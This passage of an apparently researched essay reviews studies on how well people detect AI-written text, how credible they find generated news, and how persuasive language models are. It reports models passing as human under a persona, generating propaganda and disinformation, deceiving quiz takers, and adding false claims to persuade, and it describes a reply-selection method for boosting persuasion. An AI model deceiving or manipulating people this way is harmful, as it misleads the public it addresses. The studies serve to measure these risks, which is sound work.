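One of the course's two sections got a fixed amount of extra credit for playing and didn't improve with practice. Students in the other section earned credit in proportion to their scores and did improve, but they had also received a detailed guide to the errors that models make, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the incentive. In an exit survey, whether players had read the guide predicted their scores better than any other answer. This suggests that the guide helped, though keen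 students were probably also more likely to read it.

All the machine sentences came from GPT-2 and a model of similar size called CTRL, so these players might not have done as well on GPT-3. How closely they read also limited their scores. In 100 rounds, the passage jumped to an unrelated news article instead of switching to a model, and players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5 on these rounds, compared with 2.08 overall. People who often miss a jump from one news story to another will miss plenty of smaller faults, and someone scrolling through a feed is unlikely to read more carefully than a student playing for marks.

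### When machines seem more human than people

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, studied the cues readers use to judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In six experiments, 4,600 participants judged short self-descriptions of the kind found in job profiles, holiday-home listings and dating profiles. They were right 50% to 52% of the time. They tended to answer "human" when a text used the first person, contained contractions or mentioned family, but models use all of these freely because people do. When the researchers selected machine-written profiles rich in these cues, participants judged them to be human more often than the profiles people had written.

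Readers in that situation do perceive a difference between the texts but draw the wrong conclusion from it, so their d′ is negative. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) contains an especially clear case. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen had undergraduates and online workers hold both conversations at once for five minutes and then pick the human.

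Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Their 27% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about −0.9 for a choice between two. When the instructions omitted the character, judges picked the model only 36% of the time, so they could usually spot it.

GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, also played without a character and won 21% of its games. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, won 23%. GPT-4o is far more fluent than ELIZA, yet judges identified it as a machine about as often. ELIZA's terse, evasive answers may have helped it because people don't expect a modern chatbot to talk that way. By 2025, more fluent text was not always harder to detect, and the operator's instructions could matter more than the choice of model.

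Short conversations are only a partial guide to social media, where users see many accounts and rarely question any of them. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame came closer to that setting by placing bots built on models such as GPT-4 in political discussions on the social network Mastodon. Participants misjudged who was a bot 58% of the time, according to the World Economic Forum. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) then asked more than 1,000 participants to judge posts in discussion threads, and these participants also did poorly. The researchers noticed that readers could feel some discomfort at machine-written posts without being able to identify them. That discomfort might make someone less receptive to a post, but it doesn't help much in deciding which account to report.

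### Readers with a lot of practice

The most important exception is Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*. They paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles, label each one as human or AI, and explain their decisions in a paragraph. The machine articles came from commercial chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and Anthropic's Claude). Readers who seldom used chatbots did little better than guessing. But the majority vote of five readers who often used them for writing was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the machine articles or instructed the model to sound more human. None of the five had training or feedback for the task. They relied heavily on words that chatbots overuse, as well as qualities such as formality and a lack of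 original ideas.

The majority vote somewhat overstates how accurate the individual readers were. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time, and would get two or three articles in 300 wrong. Five people are also too few to estimate what share of heavy chatbot users have this skill, and whole articles give a reader far more evidence than a two-sentence post. Even so, a result of 299 out of 300 shows that text from the leading models of 2024 could still be distinguished from human writing.

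Some readers outside the laboratory also seem to recognize machine text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. In 4.4% of them, the reviewer suggested that AI had written the book. The share was 5.7% for gardening books and 35.1% for books about generative AI, which had only 37 reviews in the sample. Some reviewers gave concrete reasons, such as formatting typical of ChatGPT or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others apparently used "AI-generated" as an insult for formulaic writing. Nobody knows which of these books a machine wrote, so the reviews can't be used to measure accuracy. But some readers raised the question without a researcher's prompting, which hardly any participant in 2020 would have had reason to do.

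### The studies of 2026

In November 2026, Tiago Ventura, Lisa Singh and Sejin Paik of Georgetown University and their co-authors published a large test of political posts in *PNAS*, Targeted News Service reported. The posts were about the 2024 US presidential debate, a more realistic subject for propaganda than recipes or holiday homes. According to SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026), 1,122 people picked out the AI-generated messages in 58.6% of comparisons. They did better with messages from TikTok and worse with those from X. They also tended to take negative messages for human and positive ones for AI, which favours campaigns that use AI mainly to attack opponents.

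If each comparison paired one human post with one machine post, as the word "comparison" suggests, 58.6% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3. A reader with this real but very weak ability would be right about 56% of the time on single posts.

Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told SMC España that the researchers had only presumed that people wrote the posts labeled human. They had screened the accounts with Botometer, a tool for spotting automated accounts that he considers unreliable, and real people also use AI to write posts. The objection is sound, but its effect on the score is probably modest. If machines had written a tenth of the supposedly human posts, participants could only have guessed on those comparisons, so they must have been right on nearly 60% of the others to average 58.6%. If machines had written a fifth, the figure would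 be 61%.

Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, avoided the problem by using human posts from before 2020. They had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3, rewrite six of these posts under four prompts, since many people now write a draft and let a model improve it. The 214 participants each judged one original and three altered posts, and their judgments were right 49% of the time. More detailed prompts made the alterations easier to spot, even when the prompt asked the model not to sound like AI.

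The researchers describe 49% as near chance, but there were three altered posts for every original, so always answering "AI-altered" would have scored 75% and always answering "human" 25%. The participants leaned toward "human" when unsure. For example, recognising 42% of the altered posts and wrongly suspecting 30% of the originals would give a score of 49% and a d′ of about 0.3, the same d′ as in the *PNAS* study.

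Loth and colleagues had people judge the origin and truth of news fragments on separate sliders. The machine-written fragments came from six models, ranging from small open ones with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They found no significant difference in average ratings between human and machine text, or between one model and another. They drew the most sweeping negative conclusion of the year, that people can't tell the two apart and that even a small, freely available model is good enough to deceive them.

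The study is too weak to support this. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so only around 46 of its 2,318 judgments can have concerned human text. It could easily have missed a true difference of nearly a third of a standard deviation, which is about the size of the sensitivity in the *PNAS* study. The comparison between models rests on more data, but similar ratings for six models don't show whether readers could tell any model's text from a person's.

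The published numbers also contradict each other. Loth and colleagues report that 1,054 participants each judged between 5 and 87 fragments, with a median of 12. At five each, they would have made 5,270 judgments, more than twice the reported total, which averages 2.2 per person. The statistics for the comparison between models imply about 2,355 judgments of machine text alone, also more than the total. Perhaps the participant count includes people who registered and never judged anything, but the paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

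People in the study who said they were familiar with fake news judged the origin of texts more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. Because so few of the texts were written by humans, this familiarity may have raised accuracy just by making people more suspicious, without making them better at telling the texts apart.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) is a systematic review of research published in 2025 and early 2026. Ramos searched one database, screened the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 records and kept 30 studies of text, images and voices. Of 24 results on text, only two were significantly above 50%. One came from 576 Hungarian readers of narrative texts, who were right 66% of the time. The other came from an experiment in which 21 women chatted with a partner who might be an AI. Those the researchers had warned of this possibility were right 85% of the time, and those not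 warned 52%. With so few participants, the exact gap is unreliable, but the targets of a covert campaign get no such warning.

The figure of two out of 24 is weaker evidence that people can't detect machine text than it sounds, because much of it results from how Ramos calculated the uncertainty. He used the number of readers as the sample size and ignored how many texts each of them judged. In OpenAI's 2020 quiz, readers scored 60% on the model with 6.7 billion parameters, with an interval of 56% to 63%. Ramos's method would widen that interval to roughly 49% to 70%, and the result would no longer count as above chance. In one of the studies he reviewed, two people who rate applications to a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but because there were only two of them, his method gives an interval that extends down to about 33%.

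Taken together, the accuracies suggest that a typical reader of 2026 has a slight ability to recognise machine text, though many of these studies were too small to establish it. University lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5. Across the studies of application statements, manuscripts and essays, the average accuracy weighted by sample size was 58%. Other groups did no better than guessing, including trainee teachers, who got 49.9% on school essays. Ramos didn't pool the results, which was reasonable given how different the tasks were.

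### Why accuracy can exceed GPT-3's 52%

People have done better at detecting text from the chatbots of the mid-2020s than text from GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was a far weaker model. This is partly because the tests differ. The *PNAS* participants could compare posts, while OpenAI's saw one article at a time. Many of the newer studies also warn participants about AI, choose educated readers or use texts longer than a social media post.

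Models have also changed in style, which has little to do with fluency. The GPT-3 of 2020 had learned only to continue text and had no particular style of its own. Given three news articles and a headline, it continued in the style of those articles. Companies later trained their models on people's ratings of answers to make them helpful and polite, and this gave chatbots recognisable habits, such as tidy formatting, an even tone and favourite words. The rewritten LinkedIn posts had more words, punctuation and paragraphs than the originals. An operator can suppress some of these habits, as happened when GPT-4.5 played a slang-using character, but simply asking the model not to sound like AI evidently wasn't enough on LinkedIn.

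Readers have changed as well. In 2020, hardly anyone outside the field had seen GPT-3's writing, and the workers in Clark and colleagues' study still expected machine text to have bad grammar. A few years later, hundreds of millions of people were reading chatbot text every week, which is how Russell and colleagues' five readers had learned to recognize it. No one has given the same test to comparable readers every year since 2020, so we can't tell how much of the higher accuracy comes from practice, the chatbots' style, or the design of the tests.

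Practised readers could matter to a campaign even if they are rare. Suppose that one reader in a hundred can reliably recognise machine text. A post that reaches 300 people then has a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them, while a post that reaches 30 has a 26% chance. A widely read fake article is therefore likely to attract an accusation, but thousands of short replies with a few dozen readers each mostly won't. The accuser would still have to convince readers who can't tell the difference and have probably seen the same accusation made against human writers.

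## How credible readers find generated news

Detection scores measure how well readers can tell whether a person or a machine wrote a story, not whether they believe it. Outside a laboratory, hardly anyone asks readers who wrote a story. Someone who sees a report about a seized ship usually decides within seconds whether to believe it, and thinks about the author only if something seems wrong.

### Hand-picked stories about a North Korean ship

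In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), Kreps, McCain and Brundage ran three survey experiments in which they asked people directly whether they believed text generated by GPT-2. Kreps is a political scientist at Cornell, and Brundage worked at OpenAI, which gave the team early access to the model.

For the first experiment, the researchers imagined a propagandist who writes the opening of a fake article, including the main lie, and has GPT-2 write the rest. They took the first two paragraphs of a real *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, had the 355-million-parameter model continue them 20 times, and picked the three most convincing results. About 125 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read each generated story, and another 125 read the real article. The workers rated the text they read as very, somewhat, not very or not at all credible.

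In *Not Your Father's Bots*, a *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted in Al Majalla, Kreps and McCain reported that 83% of readers found the real news article credible, compared with 72% for the best GPT-2 story and 58% for the worst. The three GPT-2 stories averaged about 66%. Roughly a quarter of those who read the real article would have shared it on social media, and the rate for the least credible GPT-2 story was statistically indistinguishable. However, the groups were so small that only a difference of about 11 points or more would have been detectable.

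The researchers repeated the survey later that summer with the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter models, using four stories from each and about 100 readers per story. About 75% of readers found these stories credible, which was statistically similar to the real *Times* article's 83% but still eight points lower. For any single story, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

A lucky choice of stories could account for much of the nine-point improvement from the smallest model to the larger ones, since each model had three or four stories and the smallest model's differed by 14 points. On the other hand, the larger models sometimes had only the first paragraph to work from, which may have lowered their scores.

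The stories are a better clue to what the readers were responding to. The paper's *Appendix* (2020) describes how the researchers screened out stories with obvious errors, such as a congressman who chairs the nonexistent "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee" and the claim that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both errors appear in stories that the survey's readers saw. The remaining story, from the smallest model, quotes an ambassador on "legitimate game-show celebrations".

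A majority of readers still called each of these stories credible, and fluency alone can't explain that. They had all first read two paragraphs of accurate reporting by a professional journalist, which may have made them more willing to trust what followed. The experiment had no version with a false opening, so it doesn't show how much of the credibility came from GPT-2's text.

### Stories that nobody picked

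Choosing the best of 20 outputs takes human work and hides how often the model fails. In October 2019 the researchers removed this step. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, and a short program deleted advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished final sentences without rejecting any story. About 200 people per model then each read a different story.

Readers answered three questions on four-point scales: how believable the story was, how accurate it was, and how clearly it explained the event. The researchers combined the answers into a credibility score out of 10. This makes sense only if the three questions measure much the same impression, which the researchers checked with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha:

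α = k·c / (v + (k − 1)·c)

In this formula, k is the number of questions, v is the average variance of the answers to a question, and c is the average covariance between two questions, which measures how far their answers rise and fall together. α is 0 when answers to different questions are unrelated (c = 0), and 1 when each reader gives the same answer to every question (c = v). For the three models, α was between 0.80 and 0.84, so readers who found a story believable usually also found it accurate and clear.

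| Text | Readers who found hand-picked stories credible | Average score of unpicked stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 355 million parameters | about 66% | 6.07 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | about 75% | 6.72 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | about 75% | 6.91 |
| Real *Times* article | 83% | not tested |

The gap between the two smaller models was statistically significant, but the gap between the two larger ones was not. The published values of α and c show why. For the largest model they were 0.837 and 0.351, which makes v about 0.56. The variance of the three answers added together is 3v + 6c, or about 3.8, and its square root gives a standard deviation of about 1.9 on a scale from 3 to 12. Converted to a score out of 10, that is roughly 2 points. The difference between the averages of two groups of 200 people then has a standard error of

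2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.2

The first gap, 0.65, is more than three times the standard error. The second, 0.19, is about the same size as the standard error, so chance alone would often produce it. A test comparing the whole distribution of scores also found no difference between the two larger models (p = 0.96). Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.19 would have required about 1,700 readers per model.

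These scores fit a steady rise in credibility almost as well as a levelling off. One doubling of the model's size added 0.65 points and the next added only 0.19, but the difference between those gains, 0.46, has a standard error of about 0.35. OpenAI cited all three scores when it released the full model in November 2019.

This experiment is better evidence than the first that model size affects credibility, because it used about 200 stories per model instead of three or four. But it covered only one news event, a shipping dispute that few Americans could have checked from memory. Nobody rated the real article on the ten-point scale, so it's unclear whether 6.91 is close to what it would have scored or well below. The readers were online workers, and 58% to 64% of them had college degrees, compared with about a third of American adults.

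The researchers tested the models one after another over two days, with a new group of readers each time. A difference between the groups could therefore be mistaken for a difference between the models, although the pool of workers had little time to change in two days.

### Errors that readers explained away

The survey also asked readers why they called a story credible or not. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain wrote that readers could point to grammatical and factual errors and still conclude that a story was authentic. Readers explained the errors away, and none of them said a machine had written the story.

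In 2019 few people knew that a machine could write a news article, and human journalists make mistakes too, so readers could take a wrong job title for carelessness and still believe that a ship had been seized. Readers can now suspect AI instead, like the Amazon reviewers who accused books of being AI-generated. The same faulty stories might therefore seem less credible today. But newer models make far fewer such errors, so readers have less reason to be suspicious.

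### Propaganda rewritten by Grover

A *Times* article is a demanding comparison, since much human-written disinformation is not nearly as good. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) compared machine text with real propaganda. The paper introduces Grover, a model with the same architecture as GPT-2 and up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 120 gigabytes of news. Given a headline, a date and the name of a website, Grover writes a matching article.

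The researchers took 100 articles from mainstream outlets such as Reuters and the *Guardian*, and 100 from propaganda sites such as Infowars and Natural News. Grover produced its own version of each. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated every article from 1 to 3 on how trustworthy its source seemed. A 3 meant a source the worker would trust, a 2 meant something seemed "a bit fishy", and a 1 meant the source seemed unreliable.

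Readers rated Grover's propaganda as more credible than the human-written originals, with averages of 2.42 and 2.19, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). They rated its imitations of mainstream news as less credible than the originals.

One published pair of articles suggests where some of the improvement came from. The human-written article, from Natural News, attacked water fluoridation and had an advertisement for colloidal silver mouthwash in the middle of the text. It scored 1.7 for trustworthiness. Grover's version, which imitated the *Huffington Post*, scored 2.7, even though it mentions a "fluoride vaccine" and begins its attack on fluoride by describing it as safe.

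Grover's versions of the propaganda may have lost some of the original message. When workers rated how well articles matched their headlines, Grover's propaganda averaged 2.64 and the originals 2.85. Zellers and colleagues also acknowledged that their question about trustworthiness emphasised style. Their experiment shows that a fluent model could make propaganda sound more respectable in 2019, but they didn't ask readers whether they believed the claims.

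### True and false tweets by GPT-3

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 participants to judge whether tweets were true and whether a person or a machine had written them. The 220 tweets covered 11 subjects, including vaccines and autism, climate change and the flat Earth. Twitter users had written half of them and GPT-3 the other half, and each half contained equal numbers of accurate and false tweets.

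| | Tweets by Twitter users | Tweets by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate tweets that participants judged true | 72% | 84% |
| False tweets that participants judged true | 8% | 11% |

Participants were more likely to believe tweets written by GPT-3 than tweets written by people, whether the tweets were accurate or false. The difference was 12 percentage points for accurate tweets and 3 for false ones. But relatively few participants believed false tweets from either source, so the 3-point difference means that GPT-3's false tweets convinced over a third more people than the human-written ones.

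The sensitivity measure d′ can also describe how well participants separated true tweets from false ones. It was about 2.0 for the human tweets and 2.2 for GPT-3's, so GPT-3 didn't make truth harder to recognise overall. Its tweets seem to have been clearer, since participants took 21 seconds on average to judge an accurate tweet by GPT-3 and 29 seconds for one by a Twitter user, although the tweets were about equally long.

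These participants had no measurable ability to tell whether a person or GPT-3 wrote a tweet. They answered "human" for 63% of the tweets by people and 63% of those by GPT-3, a d′ of zero. But they correctly judged whether a tweet was true about 84% of the time. The quiz lowered their average confidence in recognising AI text from 2.69 to 1.70 out of 5, while their confidence in recognising disinformation rose from 3.05 to 3.49.

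Accuracy was high largely because the topics were familiar. Most participants already knew the claims that the Earth is round and that vaccines don't cause autism. Readers have much less prior knowledge to help them judge a false report about yesterday's council meeting. Spitale and colleagues also excluded tweets that didn't follow their instructions, and GPT-3 had produced disinformation for only 80 of 102 requests. The 11% therefore applies only to outputs that contained the requested disinformation.

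### Truth and authorship in 2026

News fragments are less familiar than old arguments about vaccines. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, August 2026) analyzed 2,438 judgments by 504 people, who rated the origin and truth of each fragment on separate sliders. The paper used the same survey platform as the team's other study of news fragments, and the two appear to share much of their data.

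The researchers reported that participants were right about authorship 58.4% of the time and about truth 68.1% of the time. Their other figures suggest a wider gap. They split the judgments at the median response time, 34 seconds:

| | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|
| Right about authorship | 47.8% | 56.4% |
| Right about truth | 67.3% | 74.1% |

Each column covers about half of the judgments, so the overall figures should be close to 52% and 71%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but participants judged truth better than authorship on either set of numbers. They also did better at both tasks when they took longer, though fragments that were easier to judge may have held their attention longer.

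As in their other study, nearly all the fragments were machine-written (at most 83 of the judgments concerned human text), so the authorship scores are a poor measure of readers' ability to tell the two apart. The truth scores are less affected because the sample included many true and many false items.

Loth and colleagues also found that participants judged false AI-written items more accurately than true ones, recognising 75.1% of the false items as false and 65.8% of the true items as true. Their sensitivity to truth, a d′ of about 1.1, was half that found with GPT-3's tweets, as one would expect with less familiar claims. Participants also identified 58.6% of the false items as machine-written, but only 44.6% of the true ones.

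All of these items came from machines, so the 14-point difference can't be due to a difference between human and machine writing. People likely treated a dubious claim as a sign of a machine. If so, an accurate machine-written article attracts less suspicion than a false one, and a campaign could use accurate articles to build an account's reputation before posting false ones. The researchers raised this possibility but didn't test it.

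They also reported that people's accuracy in judging truth fell from 71.2% on their first ten fragments to 60.9% on their 21st to 30th, and suggested that flooding readers with content might wear them out. But participants averaged fewer than five judgments each, so only a small and unusually persistent group can have reached the 21st, and the decline may reflect differences between that group and the rest as much as fatigue. The most advanced model tested was GPT-4o, which is now dated, so the results could understate how believable false stories from late-2026 models are.

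### Plausibility, partisanship and the apparent source

Readers evidently compare a claim with what they already know. That is why false tweets about the flat Earth were unconvincing however well GPT-3 phrased them, and why readers didn't notice that a congressional committee in a story about sanctions didn't exist. Fluency helps most when readers can't independently judge the claim. Greater fluency can't make an implausible claim fit what people know, but a more knowledgeable model can choose details that do.

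Political loyalties affect belief too. In their remaining experiment, Kreps and colleagues had 1,506 people read a story about Central American migrants heading for the United States. Each person read either a real article from the *Huffington Post*, the Associated Press or Fox News, or GPT-2's continuation of the opening sentence of one of those articles. Some also saw a warning that the article might contain false information and AI-generated content. The researchers again used the best of 20 outputs, but GPT-2's continuation of the Associated Press article still went off topic, ending with the president of Ukraine holding a meeting.

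Democrats were less likely than Republicans to believe the news in general and GPT-2's stories in particular, and the warning reduced Democrats' belief more. Readers who followed the news online every day were also more sceptical, and better at telling GPT-2's stories from the real ones. The stories did little to change readers' views on policy. Only about 47 Republicans read each of the nine versions of the text, so their answers to any single version have a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

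More sceptical readers aren't necessarily more accurate, however. Loth and colleagues found no significant correlation between political orientation and the accuracy of people's judgments (r = −0.10). In their kill-chain analysis, people familiar with fake news were somewhat more likely to suspect that a text was machine-generated (r = 0.20), but hardly any more accurate.

The apparent source may matter as much as the text. GPT-2's stories about the ship began with the *Times*'s reporting, and Grover's fluoride article imitated the style of a mainstream outlet. Kreps and McCain thought a propagandist was more likely to imitate a fringe site such as InfoWars or ZeroHedge, whose readers expect a different style and already trust different people. A model can copy either style, but it can't publish on the outlet's website, so a campaign still needs a site or an account that its intended readers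 trust.

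## Whether larger models change more minds

The GPT-2 stories that Kreps and colleagues tested did little to change readers' views on foreign policy, but the survey could only have picked up a large change. About 167 people read each version of the story about migrants. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, which is typical, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of

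30 × √(1/167 + 1/167) ≈ 3.3

and only a gap of six or seven points would stand out from chance. Pooling several versions helps, but a shift of two or three points would still be hard to see. Later experiments have put the effect of a single message from much better models at around six points, so the null result is weak evidence that GPT-2 couldn't persuade anyone.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

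Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran a more sensitive test in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Russia or Iran. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point and had it generate three articles. They also gave it three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the main point of each original, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the Mexican border. Each person answered on four topics without reading anything and on the other two after reading an article.

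| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, minus two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with the better prompt and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

With no human selection, GPT-3 was nearly as persuasive as the propagandists. After a few minutes of human editing, it was equally persuasive. The last row overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, though, because the researchers used the same survey results to pick the best articles. If readers were spread evenly over all the articles, each article had about 390 readers and its score had a standard error of 2.5 points. Picking the highest-scoring of three equally persuasive articles would then add about two points by chance. A propagandist would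 also have to guess which article was best before publishing it.

The jump from GPT-2's null result to GPT-3's 19 points probably owes more to the questions asked than to the models, so it shouldn't be read as a threshold between them. Goldstein and colleagues, who tested GPT-3, found that human-written propaganda moved agreement by 23 points. They asked about a specific claim that the article had just made, and few Americans can have had firm views on who was paying for the wall. Kreps and colleagues, who tested GPT-2, asked about policy, on which people do have firm views.

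### Twenty-four models, one experiment

Neither team compared how models of different sizes affect opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) did so with 24 models in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. Twenty-two were openly available models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each further on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading commercial models of the time. Each model generated three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, including assisted suicide, foreign aid and the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages.

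In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults took part. Of these, 75% read one machine-written message, 5% read a human-written one that earlier research had found persuasive, and 20% read nothing. All then rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100.

A message from a model of average size moved support by 5.8 points. Persuasiveness rose with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, so that going from a model with N₁ parameters to one with N₂ added

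1.26 × ln(N₂/N₁)

points. Doubling the size added 0.9 points and multiplying it by ten added 2.9. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters buys 2.9 points for 63 billion extra parameters, and the next 2.9 points cost 630 billion. This is what the researchers meant by sharply diminishing returns. They found no significant difference between Claude 3 Opus and Qwen1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly outdid the human-written messages. However, each of the smallest models had only about 340 readers, so these comparisons could easily miss a gap of three points.

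The effect of model size also varied by issue. Messages about affirmative action changed people's views little, whichever model generated them, while messages about veterans' healthcare changed views much more, and their effect grew more with model size.

A logarithmic curve has no ceiling. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, it is a straight line, and the fit didn't improve when the researchers added terms that would have let the line bend. If the line continued, developers would gain another 2.9 points each time they made their models ten times larger. The case for an approaching ceiling depends on why the larger models did better.

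### Coherence and taking the right side

Hackenburg and colleagues scored every message from 0 to 3 on what they called task completion. A message earned one point for being mostly grammatical and legible, one for being on the topic, and one for arguing for the position the prompt had asked for. GPT-4 did most of the scoring, after its judgments matched the researchers' 96% of the time on a sample of 200 messages.

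The researchers estimated that models with an average task completion score of 2 or less were entirely unpersuasive. Persuasiveness rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Message length, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary, moral language and emotional language didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. After the researchers adjusted for task completion, the advantage of larger models shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

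A simplified example shows how this could produce the curve. Suppose a usable message moves readers by 8 points, and a message that is garbled, off topic or on the wrong side moves nobody. A model that generates usable messages half the time will average 4 points, and one that does so 95% of the time will average 7.6. Greater reliability cannot raise the average above 8. Larger models in this example fail less often, but their usable messages are no more persuasive than a small model's.

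Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo already had perfect scores of 3, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected larger models to be little more persuasive. On this account, the persuasiveness of single messages levels off once the text is reliably fluent and argues the intended side. GPT-2 was well short of that point, and its story about migrants changed subject to a meeting held by the president of Ukraine. By 2024, some models small enough to run on a good home computer had reached that point or come close.

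The explanation is plausible but uncertain. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance and couldn't assign task completion at random, so something else that improves with model size may be responsible. A coherent argument on the right side gets a 3 whether it is dull or brilliant, so the score wouldn't rise if later models argued better. The third question is about following instructions, which a fluent model can fail to do.

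Single messages are still the right thing to test for much of the worry about misinformation. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, points out that they resemble the social media posts, advertisements, emails and short opinion articles that voters see. Tailoring such messages to the reader doesn't obviously make them more persuasive either. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) included personal data in GPT-4's prompts and found that the resulting messages were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

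### What conversation and training add

Unlike a post, a chatbot can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with 19 models. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers varied the models, their instructions and their training, and compared participants' opinions with those of a control group on a 100-point scale.

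| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 points |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 points |
| Ten times as much computation in the first stage of training | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points |
| Training a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 points |
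| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Information about the person | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size. They differed in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and this difference affected persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computation was projected to. The researchers found no reliable relation between scale and persuasion among the models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

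A small organisation could use the method in the fifth row. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models only to imitate successful conversations produced almost no gain.

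Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), however, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A study can easily miss a three-point difference without thousands of participants, so the larger experiment deserves more weight, at least for the kind of conversation it tested.

### More claims, and more false ones

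The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 of these claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point gain in persuasion.

Accuracy fell at the same time. When GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, a fact-checking model that the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Because GPT-4o also made more claims under these instructions, a participant met nine or ten false claims in one conversation instead of about two. The post-training that made the newer GPT-4o more persuasive also lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated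 effect of 15.9 points, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

The falsehoods may be a by-product of producing so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to make information up, and it was no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The distinction matters less for misinformation risk, because someone who wants to persuade people and doesn't care about truth will choose the most persuasive settings, and in 2025 those settings produced more false statements.

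### Against people who were paid to persuade

Most of these experiments tested arguments for policies, which aren't true or false. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured deception directly by using quiz questions with two possible answers. A persuader chatted with each quiz taker and argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for convincing them.

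In 67.5% of cases, quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. These last two figures overstate the effect of deception, because people who took the quiz alone got 30% of the questions wrong. Claude's deception lowered accuracy by 15 points and the humans' by 8.

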